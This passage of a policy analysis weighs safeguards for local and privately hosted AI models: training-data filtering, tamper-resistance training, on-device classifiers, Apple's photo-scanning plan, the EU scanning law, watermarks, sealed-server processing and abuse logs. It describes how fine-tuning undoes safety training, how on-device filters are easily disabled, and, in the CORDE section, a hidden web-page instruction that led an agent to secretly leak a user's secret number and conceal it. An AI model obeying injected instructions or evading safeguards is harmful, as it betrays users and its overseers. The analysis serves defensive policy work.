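Controls that make local models harder to get or use could keep some dangerous people on services that might detect them. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, went back to ChatGPT after her ban instead of downloading a model that nobody monitored. Critics object that criminals will ignore all these rules, so the controls will bind only people who obey the law. This is largely right for determined gangs, but many dangerous people are less determined.

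How much a control is worth depends on how many people it inconveniences. As a hypothetical example, suppose a control takes each user an hour to get through, and that a million ordinary people and 1,000 misusers would otherwise run local models. If the extra hour deters 300 of the misusers, and they return to a hosted service that catches half of them, providers detect 150 misusers they would otherwise have missed. Ordinary people lose up to a million hours, or about 6,700 hours for each misuser detected. Nobody has measured what share of misusers would actually give up on local models.

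A control that takes an hour to bypass also deters misuse only if each misuser has to spend that hour. Once somebody posts unlocked weights or a program with the logging removed, the next misuser can find them with a search engine, and the control mostly burdens people who want to obey the law. Identity checks at cloud companies hold up better, because each criminal has to get past them separately and the company can shut down a stolen account once it notices. These checks deter people who need a large model, but not those who only need one that runs on a laptop.

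## Safeguards built into the model or the device

When someone runs a model on a laptop, any safeguard has to be built into the model or run on the device. Some of these safeguards only withhold dangerous help, while others also report the user to someone else, such as a company or the police.

If a local model refuses to answer the person with chest pain after taking an illegal drug, their drug use still stays secret. If the software reported the question, the local model would be no more private than a hosted one.

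| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it discloses | Who can disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | The model learning specialist knowledge, such as risky virology | Nothing | A skilled user with enough data and computing power |
| Training the model to resist tampering | The easiest ways of undoing its safety training | Nothing | A user with modest skill and hardware |
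| A separate classifier shipped with the model | Accidental and careless misuse | Nothing, if the results stay on the device | Anyone who controls the software |
| Matching photos against known abuse images, as Apple planned | Storing those images in the company's cloud | The matching photos, to the company and then a child-protection body | Anyone, by not using the cloud service |
| Scanning AI conversations on the device | Some planned crimes, if a warning arrives in time | Flagged conversations, to a company or the police | Anyone who can install other software |
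| Watermarks and provenance marks | Very little directly, though they help to trace outputs | That a model made something, and perhaps which model | Anyone who controls the software, with some effort |

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Chatbots usually learn to refuse dangerous requests late in training, after they have been trained on much of the internet. The dangerous knowledge remains in the weights, and further training, called fine-tuning, can bring it back into use. With filtering, developers remove dangerous documents before training starts, so the model never learns what they contain.

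In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. The simplest version dropped every document containing two or more of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

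Many of those documents were harmless, so for the final stage of training the researchers also tried a more selective filter, which passed suspicious documents to a classifier that separated risky biology from ordinary biology. This filter removed 5% of the documents in that stage, compared with 9.4% for the simple version. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

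The researchers tested the filtered models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They did not test whether anyone could make a weapon. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format that did not show the model the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance in that format.

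The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The models remained resistant throughout, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Filtering caused no measurable loss in abilities unrelated to biology, such as general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, but it is unclear how much less useful the models would be to a biologist.

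This is the best published result for any safeguard inside an open-weight model, but the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip. An attacker's main difficulty would be finding the right documents and knowing how to use them. The experiment also ended at 10,000 steps, so nobody knows how many more would have defeated the safeguard.

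The filtered models still answered questions about dangerous material well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. The researchers argue that people who can find such a passage can read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact but less so for a project that depends on combining information from fifty papers, which is the sort of work people want a model for.

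The models in this experiment were also small; Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need more thorough filtering. They also cite a study that found filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### Virology and hacking

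Filtering works best when dangerous knowledge is in documents that few other tasks need. A model can help with tax returns, poetry and most medical questions without having read how a flu virus becomes more transmissible. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can give lasting protection. Filtering has not given such protection against simple tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to obey harmful requests, or against knowledge of very narrow topics.

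They leave open whether it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders use much the same skills. A programmer who looks for a flaw in order to fix it does most of the same work as someone who wants to exploit it, and software that encrypts a company's backups has a lot in common with ransomware. Removing everything a hacker could learn from would make the model useless to the programmers who make up much of its market, but if the developer removed only the hacking manuals, a good programming model could probably work out much of what was missing.

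Moonshot says it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but the model still did well in AISI's hacking tests. Moonshot has not released a version trained on the full data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cut made any difference.

Fraud is even harder to prevent by filtering training data, because romance scams use the same language as love letters. Developers can and should remove child abuse images from an image generator's training data, but the generator may still produce such images by combining what it learned from separate, harmless pictures. Filtering is therefore most useful against rare crimes that require expert knowledge, such as making a biological weapon, and does little about the misuse that providers report most often.

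### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also train a finished model so that its safeguards are harder to undo. One of the best methods, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous examples and uses a second set of harmless examples to preserve its ordinary processing. Researchers sometimes add latent adversarial training, in which they disturb the model's internal signals to provoke bad behaviour and then train the model to behave well anyway.

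Before any tampering, circuit breaking suppressed the risky biology about as well as filtering did, with similarly little harm to general ability, but it was much less durable. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said the best methods of this kind withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred. The filtered models withstood at least fifty times as many.

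Circuit breaking also wore off quickly when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmless text. A company that adapts a protected model to its own documents could therefore weaken the protection without meaning to. Another method, TAR, reduced models' useful abilities more. In earlier tests by other researchers, it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected models better than either did alone. The filtered models' main weakness was that they could use a dangerous passage somebody had given them, and circuit breaking made them much worse at this. But no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the test, perhaps because it familiarized them with the style of the questions.

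As with locked weights, only the first person to defeat a safeguard has to do the work, because others can download the altered copy. Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face from which someone had deliberately removed the safeguards. A tamper-resistant model might delay the first altered copy by days or weeks, and it could stop people who would never look for an altered copy. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards burdensome.

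### Classifiers that run beside the model

Some developers publish safety classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, that can check prompts and answers without sending them off the user's computer. The program that runs the model passes each prompt to the classifier, then the answer, and shows a refusal if the classifier flags either.

On a hosted service, the company controls the program that runs the model and calls the classifier, but on a home computer the user does. The model works without the classifier, so the user can choose a program that never calls it. Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable and exclude them from their list of safeguards made for open-weight models.

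Built-in safeguards still have some value. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends them to guard against accidental harm and unsophisticated misusers, and to help developers who want to build safe products. A school that runs a local model for its pupils can keep a safety classifier on because it controls the computers. A phone maker could do the same with a built-in assistant.

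People may turn off a classifier that often refuses harmless requests. If it wrongly blocked 1% of someone's 50 daily prompts, they would get a needless refusal about every other day. Refusals were already a common reason for members of r/LocalLLaMA to prefer altered models. A developer who wants people to leave the classifier on therefore has to let some borderline requests through.

### Apple's plan to match photos

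A check on the user's device counts as client-side scanning when it inspects content before encryption and can report a match to an outsider. Apple published the most detailed design for such a system in August 2021. The system was meant to find known child sexual abuse images among photos that American users uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage service.

Software on the phone would first convert each photo into a short number with a method called NeuralHash. NeuralHash was designed to give the same number even after someone had resized or compressed the picture, whereas an ordinary digital fingerprint changes completely if a single pixel changes.

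The phone would then compare the number with a list of hashes from child-safety organisations. Apple planned to use only hashes that at least two organisations in different countries had supplied, so that no single government could add its own hashes. The list was encrypted, and nothing on the phone would show whether a photo matched. The phone would attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to every upload.

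Apple could read nothing in the vouchers until an account had about 30 matches. Each matching voucher contained one share of a key, and any 30 shares would reveal it. The method resembles finding a line from points. Two points fix a straight line, but a single point fits endlessly many. Apple needed a curve that takes 30 points to fix:

*f*(*x*) = key + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₂₉*x*²⁹

Each share is one point on the curve. With 30 shares, Apple could calculate the whole curve and read off the key, but with 29, every possible key would still fit the points.

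After that, an Apple employee would look at low-resolution copies of only the matching photos. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports.

The threshold greatly reduced the risk of a false accusation. Suppose NeuralHash wrongly matches one photo in a million, and a user has 10,000 photos. The expected number of false matches is 0.01, so about 1% of such users would have at least one. Across a billion users, that would be 10 million people. But if the errors are independent, the chance that an innocent user has 30 is

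0.01³⁰ ÷ 30! ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹³

which is effectively zero. Apple promised only that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year, which allowed for much worse performance than this.

On the same day, Apple announced a second feature, which analyses pictures in children's messages on the phone itself and blurs nudity. Apple at first planned to notify the parents of younger children who chose to look anyway, but dropped the notifications before release. A reader quoted by Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*, notes that this feature keeps nudity away from children, while scanning laws aim to catch adults. The version that only blurs pictures is still in use, but Apple never launched the system that would have reported people.

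### Objections and withdrawal

In October 2021, 14 security researchers, most of whom had also co-written *Keys under doormats*, published *Bugs in Our Pockets*. Their main objection was that a phone that can look for abuse images can look for anything else, such as a protest poster, if the list it searches against is changed. The phone's owner cannot tell what the encrypted hashes on the list stand for. Apple said it would refuse any government that asked it to add other material. That promise would have been hard to rely on in countries such as Britain, where the law lets the government give companies secret orders.

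They also objected that client-side scanning searches everybody, including people under no suspicion. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises their view of it as bulk interception spread across every device. They thought it made little difference that the search happens on the phone, because somebody else decides what to search for and receives the results.

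Putting the scanner on the phone also gives criminals a copy to study. They can test pictures in private until one escapes detection, or create harmless-looking pictures that match and send them to somebody they dislike. Less than two weeks after Apple's announcement, a programmer extracted an early version of NeuralHash from Apple's software, and others soon produced two different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the final version, and that a second, secret hash on its servers would catch such false matches. An abuser could also have avoided the scanning by switching off iCloud Photos.

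The Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity that searches for abuse material, says that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy. Apple's design would mostly have preserved the privacy of innocent users, since nobody would have looked at their photos. The stronger objections are about what a government could later make the same system do.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also announced Advanced Data Protection, the encrypted backup setting that Britain later tried to get around. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, Apple explained its decision by arguing, much as its critics had, that scanning for one kind of content would open the way to bulk surveillance.

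### The EU's proposal on private messages

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law to make messaging and hosting services detect child abuse material and grooming (adults approaching children online to abuse them). The proposal, which opponents call "Chat Control", covered encrypted messages, so services would probably have had to scan them on people's devices. EU governments dropped compulsory detection from their position in November 2025, according to CADE Project's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law*.

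Temporary EU rules already allow companies to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. The rules lapsed on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament rejected an extension, but the EU restored them in July until 3 April 2028. Parliament secured an exclusion for end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. France accepted the rules but complained that the exclusion's wording was "very broad", according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

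The permanent law remains unsettled. By mid-November, at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants searches to target specific users, require prior approval and cover only known material. Searches limited to known material would miss an image just made with a local model, because it would not be on any list of hashes. The Commission says reports of newly created abuse material have risen more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI.

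The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records a provisional agreement, as of June, that the law would not oblige anyone to decrypt messages or create access to them. But a document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which is leading the talks for the governments, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) reports a warning from the German Bar Association that this could allow client-side scanning. A company could then choose to scan messages on the phone, but the law would not force it to.

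Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against scanning without suspicion. The negotiators aim to finish on 8 December, but Reuter considers this far from certain. If they fail, the temporary rules stay in force.

None of these versions seems to cover a local model. The proposal applies to companies that store content or carry messages between people, and someone who runs a model on their own laptop uses neither kind of service.

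### Why conversations are harder to scan than photos

Matching a known image requires no judgement about its content, because a person has already decided that it is illegal. A classifier that looks for new images has to assess images that nobody has reviewed, and it can be badly wrong. In 2021, Google's software flagged photos that a father in San Francisco had taken for a doctor to show his toddler's infection. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that the police had cleared him but Google had not restored his account.

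Text depends even more on context. According to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, Parliament wanted in March 2026 to allow text-scanning software only if it could detect suspicious patterns without working out what a message was about. This limit protects privacy, but a scanner for AI conversations could hardly work within it. The software would have to interpret what users write, and perhaps what they wrote last week, to tell a thriller writer from someone planning a kidnapping.

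Apple's threshold would not solve this problem. It suited the detection of abuse images because people who collect them often have hundreds, while an innocent person's false matches are rare and mostly unrelated to each other. Suppose a scanner for conversations also needed 30 flags before it reported anyone. A crime novelist who sends 2,000 prompts a year, 2% of which set off the classifier, would collect 40 flags and be reported. Someone who asked five questions about attacking a school would collect at most five flags, too few for a report.

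Lowering the threshold to one flag would catch more attackers, but it would also report a huge number of innocent people. If the classifier were wrong about 0.1% of prompts, someone who sent 2,000 prompts a year and never wrote about crime would trigger two false flags a year on average. Human reviewers could dismiss most of these reports, but they would need to read enough of each conversation to understand it, which exposes far more than a low-resolution copy of a known photo does.

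The owner of an ordinary computer could remove the scanner as easily as they could remove a compulsory log. Apple could have enforced its plan only because it controls both the iPhone's software and iCloud. A phone maker with a built-in local assistant would have similar control, so reporting could work best on the devices of people who never chose a local model for privacy. People who want that privacy would have a strong incentive to use something else.

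### Watermarks and provenance marks

Some safeguards mark what a model produces instead of intervening in the conversation. These provenance marks record where content came from. They can be labels stored with a picture or watermarks hidden in the picture or text.

One common way to watermark text uses the fact that a model usually has several reasonable choices for its next token. A secret rule divides the possible tokens into two halves each time, and the software makes the model slightly prefer the half called "green". Readers notice nothing, but someone who knows the rule can count the green tokens. Ordinary text should contain about half, so the test is

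*z* = (*g* − *T* ÷ 2) ÷ √(*T* ÷ 4)

where *T* is the number of tokens, *g* is the number of green ones, and *z* shows how far the count is from chance. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, *z* is about 5.7, which would happen by luck about once in 100 million texts. If 14 of 20 are green, the share is the same but luck would produce it about once in 20. The method can therefore identify a long propaganda article but not a one-line threat.

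For a local model, the program that picks each token usually adds the watermark, so the user can run one that leaves it out. Labels are weaker still, because many websites discard them when someone uploads a picture. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that people can get around these marks, but finds them valuable for studying how AI-generated content spreads. For example, investigators could use them to tell that a batch of abuse images probably came from one generator, though they would still need other evidence to find the person who used it.

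A watermark that identified the user would be more helpful to police but far worse for privacy. For example, somebody who used a local model to polish an anonymous complaint about an employer could be identified from the text.

Developers can also mark a model's weights. If each approved recipient of a restricted model received a slightly different copy, the developer could trace a leaked copy to whoever leaked it. This might have discouraged the person who leaked LLaMA in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute compares such methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, and thinks the main obstacle is getting the websites that distribute models to use them.

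## Private hosted services that keep some monitoring

A hosted service controls its software, so it can run a safeguard that users cannot remove. If it could also prevent its staff from reading prompts, it might keep some users who would otherwise switch to a local model. Apple, Meta and a start-up called Confer already run AI models inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are sealed parts of processors, and OpenAI has begun testing the same approach. These services differ greatly in what they can still do about misuse.

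### One prompt through a sealed server

Suppose the person with chest pain wants to send the question about the illegal drug to a model inside a TEE. Before sending it, the app uses remote attestation to verify what the server is running. The server's processor produces a statement signed with the chip's secret key. The statement includes a measurement, which is a short digest of the software and settings the TEE started with. Changing one line of the code would change the whole measurement. The app checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the one the company has published.

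The app and the TEE then agree on an encryption key without ever sending it. In one common method, Diffie–Hellman, both sides know a base *g* and a prime number *p*. The app picks a secret number *a*, the TEE picks a secret number *b*, and they exchange the remainders of *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ after division by *p*. Each side raises what it received to its own secret power, and both arrive at the same result:

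key = (*g*ᵇ)ᵃ mod *p* = (*g*ᵃ)ᵇ mod *p*

With *g* = 5, *p* = 23, *a* = 6 and *b* = 15, the app sends 8, the TEE sends 19, and both calculate a key of 2. Someone watching the connection sees 8 and 19 but not *a* or *b*. Real systems use far larger numbers, or a related method based on elliptic curves, to make it impractical to work out the secrets from the values sent.

The signed statement has to cover both the TEE's software and the number the TEE sends. Otherwise, the company could forward a genuine statement from a TEE, substitute its own number, and read everything.

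The app encrypts the question, and the company's ordinary servers pass it to the TEE. Software inside the TEE decrypts the question, and the model answers it. During this step, the question is readable only in memory that the hardware prevents the machine's operating system and administrators from reading. The TEE encrypts the answer and sends it back. It then deletes the question and answer or stores them encrypted with a key that the company does not hold.

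This arrangement could prevent some very large disclosures. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that the *New York Times* lawsuit compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. A company that stored only encrypted chats and had no key could not have produced them in readable form.

### What still leaks, and whom the user must trust

The operator may still learn who has an account, how they pay, when they connect and how much text they send. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that someone who sees only encrypted traffic can often infer a conversation's subject from the sizes and timing of the packets as the chatbot's answer arrives piece by piece. Services can reduce this leak by padding or grouping the packets.

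The prompt's contents can also leave the TEE when the model uses a tool. If it searches the web for the drug's side effects, the search engine receives the query. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a TEE does not by itself restrict what its software sends over the network. A program that copied every prompt to the company would pass attestation if the company had published that program's measurement, so someone independent has to read the code.

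Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit WhatsApp's Private Inference system before it launched AI features for the app. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that compromised the system's privacy, all of which Meta fixed. The auditors warn that any input the measurement leaves out can become a weakness. For example, if it omitted a settings file, whoever ran the server might redirect the software's logs without changing the measurement.

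Users must also trust the chip maker. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that TEEs separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. This helps only while the chip is secure. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the keys Intel and AMD chips use for attestation, using less than $1,000 of equipment connected to a server's memory. Someone with such a key can forge the signed statement. Chip makers generally do not promise to resist physical attacks. An outsider would struggle to reach a machine in a data centre, but the company that owns it could do so easily.

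Attestation may not flag a vulnerable system even after researchers publish the flaw. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, some vulnerable Intel systems still passed as trusted months after two sets of flaws became public in 2022.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on whom the user fears. A TEE protects well against a curious employee, a later data breach or a court order for old chats, because none of them can expose text that the company never kept. It protects less well against a company determined to cheat, or a government that can secretly order the company to change the software.

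### Confer, Apple and Meta

Moxie Marlinspike, who co-created Signal and opposes the monitoring of AI chats, built Confer to run open-weight models inside a TEE. Users log in with a passkey, a cryptographic credential stored on a phone or computer. The app derives the encryption keys for saved chats from the passkey, so Confer can store a user's history but can't read it.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple says it keeps no user data after answering and that its support engineers cannot see the data. It publishes the servers' software images and parts of their source code, and an iPhone sends requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address from Apple. However, Apple both designs the chips and runs the service, so the chip maker is not independent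 of the operator.

Meta introduced Private Processing in 2025 for features such as summarizing WhatsApp messages, then used it for Incognito Chat, a private conversation with the Meta AI chatbot. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes a system built on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips. Incognito Chat handles only text, so it cannot generate abuse images. Meta has also announced Side Chat, which would let people ask Meta AI for private help within an existing WhatsApp conversation.

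| Service | What the operator can still see | What it can still do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Confer | Account and payment details, connection times, encrypted chats | Rely on the model's refusals, add a filter inside the TEE, or close an account |
| Private Cloud Compute | That an eligible Apple device sent a request, when, and roughly how long it was | Rely on refusals and filters, or limit the number of requests |
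| Incognito Chat | The WhatsApp account data that Meta holds anyway, and when its servers receive requests | Rely on refusals and filters, or restrict the feature to text |

None of these operators receives conversations for its staff to review, so none can refer users to the police as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Apple and Meta also designed their systems to avoid linking a request to a particular person, which makes it difficult to ban someone for what they asked. An attacker who confides only in a chatbot would be about as hard to detect on Incognito Chat as on a local model, and would need no special hardware and no download beyond WhatsApp.

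Some in the privacy movement have reservations about these services. On a privacy forum, in the discussion *Signal’s Creator Is Helping Encrypt Meta AI*, one member assumed that Meta would still collect metadata, such as who uses the service and when. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. It advises people who want AI in their chats to run it on their own devices. Anyone persuaded by this would move to a local model even if a TEE service were available.

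Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) make a related criticism for the EFF in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. They argue that the promise of end-to-end encryption becomes less clear when a phone has to send messages to a company's server for AI processing. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the phone, and they doubt that TEEs on servers solve the problem. The EFF wants AI built into devices to have no access to encrypted conversations unless the user opts in.

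The criticism applies more strongly to messaging than to chatbots. Meta already couldn't read WhatsApp messages, so sending one to a TEE adds a risk, and the friend who wrote it may not have agreed to that. Ordinary chatbot providers can read users' questions, so someone who leaves ChatGPT for Confer's TEE gains privacy even if every doubt about the hardware is justified.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

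OpenAI has designed a system that keeps more of its monitoring. Its software already checked requests from businesses with zero-retention contracts, but it checked each one separately and could miss a pattern across them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

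In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a way to examine related requests together without letting staff read them (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). The prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software checks related conversations for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* adds that the software then discards the text and keeps only narrow signals about any abuse it found.

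When the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert and can decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. OpenAI's staff do not see the flagged conversation unless the customer shares it, perhaps to appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and reporting, as it already did under zero-retention contracts.

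OpenAI began testing Private Safety Processing with early customers and planned to start a wider rollout in September. It published a technical white paper on 22 September and, a week later, presented the system as part of a package called Private Intelligence. On 25 November, it began testing the other half of the package, Private Inference, which runs the model itself in a TEE. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, describes that test as an alpha for a small group of business customers. He does not report whether the wider rollout of Private Safety Processing has begun.

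Neither half covers consumer ChatGPT, though OpenAI seems to want to extend private processing to it. In the job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing*, the company seeks engineers to build private inference and storage for ChatGPT and future consumer devices, and to integrate the private systems with its safety systems.

Limiting each alert to a category and a severity also limits how much it can disclose. If a review can produce *m* different signals, then

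information released ≤ *n* × log₂ *m* bits

after *n* reviews. With 15 categories, four levels of severity and a "no alert" result, *m* is 61 and each review releases less than 6 bits. After 10,000 reviews, the limit is about 59,000 bits, enough to spell out some 1,200 words. An honest classifier would reveal far less than that, but someone who tampered with it could use a long series of harmless-looking alerts to smuggle out a document. Shiina and colleagues confirm that the system permits only predefined, bounded signals in each review, and they regard the cumulative disclosure over many reviews as an open problem.

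Relying on signals also removes the provider's human reviewers, so the customer has to sort real threats from false alarms. An analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, says zero retention moves the burden of forensic work without removing it. He thinks the design is feasible and the hard part is verifying what the system found.

This can work when the suspect is a bank employee, because the bank can read the conversation and question the employee. It could also expose a stolen API key, if the owner received an alert about requests it never made. It works less well when the customer is the criminal, since OpenAI can close the account but has little to give the police. A private person using ChatGPT has no employer to investigate an alert, so a consumer version would have to ban people based on alerts alone, ignore most alerts, or release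 some conversations to a human reviewer.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's private computing team, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Appeals are awkward because a customer whom OpenAI has wrongly banned may have to disclose the conversation it paid to keep private.

Anthropic, by contrast, at first required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Сизов's *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (2026) reports that the policy angered some customers that handle sensitive data. In September, Anthropic announced its own alternative. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026) reports that the data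 stay in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys, automated monitoring sends its alerts straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

The dispute is good evidence that retention rules matter to large customers and that providers will change their systems to keep those customers. It is weaker evidence that customers were about to move to local models on their own servers, because a bank that objected to Anthropic's rule could sign a contract with OpenAI and still use a leading model.

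### Patterns without single conversations

A provider may want to know how people misuse its models without investigating individual users. Anthropic built a system for this called Clio and described it in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Clio discards groups with too few people or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that still reveal something private. Analysts can study the remaining groups without reading individual chats.

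Anthropic used Clio to analyze a million conversations with Claude. Clio also helped find a network of accounts using similar prompts to write spam for search engines, though no single conversation looked like a clear breach of the rules. It helped find false alarms too, such as classifiers mistaking fights in *Dungeons & Dragons* for real violence. In a test on artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio recovered the correct pattern 94% of the time.

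Clio's models process conversations on Anthropic's servers, so Clio alone does not hide prompts from the provider. A company could run a similar system inside a TEE and release only descriptions of large groups of conversations. It would then learn about new kinds of fraud without being able to read users' chats.

The minimum group size that protects privacy also hides a lone attacker. If analysts could see only groups of at least 1,000 people, a person planning to attack a school would appear only as part of a much broader group, such as people writing about violence. Lowering the minimum to one would reveal the attacker but would also show analysts summaries of everyone else's conversations. Shiina and colleagues similarly say that suspected abuse may require more context than aggregate patterns provide.

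### A log of everything that leaves

Shiina and colleagues propose that a private AI service should "confine or declare". The TEE confines a user's data by default, including summaries and anything else derived from it. If the software needs to send some of the data out, it may do so only after recording exactly what it will send, to whom and why, in a log that the user can inspect. The log runs in a second TEE.

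In their demonstration, a user gave an AI agent a secret reference number and asked it not to share the number with any outside service. The user then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address and not mention it. The agent followed the instruction and gave the user only the opening hours. The log recorded the outgoing request, including the number, so the user could discover the leak, although the log did not prevent it.

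The user could then report the incident without revealing the secret to the provider. A second agent read the saved conversation inside the TEE, identified the web page as the cause and wrote a report that left out the secret. The software recorded this report in the log before sending it to the provider.

A provider could try to cheat by keeping two logs and showing the user the clean one. Each log therefore has its own cryptographic identity. Before sending any data, the user's device checks which log the AI service writes to, and later checks that the records come from the same log. The log also numbers each user's records, so a missing record leaves a gap in the numbering.

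The system, called CORDE, adds almost no time to a task. Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents make many calls to simulated services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 153.66 seconds without the log and 154.34 seconds with it, an increase of 0.44%. The model did poorly, completing only 13.28% of the tasks, but its rate was the same with and without the log. All 13,402 requests that the outside services received matched a record in the log.

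The design relies on providers caring about their reputation. A provider could hide information in an innocent-looking record, and Shiina and colleagues assume that it would avoid this because the record would remain as evidence. Most users will probably never read their logs, but mass disclosure would still be risky for the provider. If 1% of users check and the provider secretly sends out data on 1,000 of them, the chance that none of those 1,000 checks is

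0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.004%

If it sends out data on one person, the chance that nobody notices is 99%.

This design would make it difficult to report threats to the police. Someone planning an attack could check the log, learn that the service had reported them, and flee or act sooner. Delaying the log entry would break CORDE's promise that users who request their records will receive every disclosure made so far. To report dangerous people without warning them, the provider would need an exception to that promise, perhaps a fixed delay of some weeks, announced to everyone in advance.

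### Whether a sealed classifier is a scanner

If a classifier inside a TEE only blocks answers, it sends nothing out, so the operator learns no more than it would from the model's own refusals. If the classifier can also report users, it resembles client-side scanning, because software the user did not choose searches everything they write and can alert someone else. Critics of Apple's photo-scanning plan argued that a government could order new entries for the list of forbidden photos. By the same reasoning, a government could order a new category for the classifier.

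Where the scanning happens does matter in some ways. A phone scanner searches material on a device its owner thought was private, whereas a chatbot user has chosen to send a question. People can also stop using a chatbot more easily than a phone. Hosting the classifier helps the provider because users cannot delete it or copy it to test which wording escapes detection.

If the classifier is secret, however, honest users cannot check what it flags. Attestation can prove that the classifier has not changed, but not which content it targets. If the provider publishes it so that outsiders can check it for political bias, criminals can practise against it. A reasonable compromise might let independent auditors test it privately and publish the list of categories. The public attestation measurement would then change whenever the classifier did, so the provider could not add a category unnoticed.

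A reporting classifier therefore gives its operator much the same power as a phone scanner does, although it covers fewer parts of a person's life. The danger depends largely on what the classifier can release. An alert that names one of 15 published categories exposes far less than a copy of the conversation, but is much less useful to the police.

### Evidence that private services keep people from leaving

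*Meta AI's Incognito Chat* treats it as a real loss when people do not ask about worrying symptoms. Private services could lead people to ask some of those questions, which would be a benefit even if none of them had been about to install a local model. Heavy use of a private service would therefore not show that it had kept people from switching to local models.

Private services could even reduce the number of misusers that providers detect, because they also attract people from ordinary monitored services. Suppose 1,000 misusers would otherwise run local models and 9,000 would otherwise use a service that catches half of them. A new private service attracts 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, and catches a share *q* of those who come. Then

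change in detections = 300 × *q* − 900 × (0.5 − *q*)

| Share of misusers the private service catches | Gained from local models | Lost from the ordinary service | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
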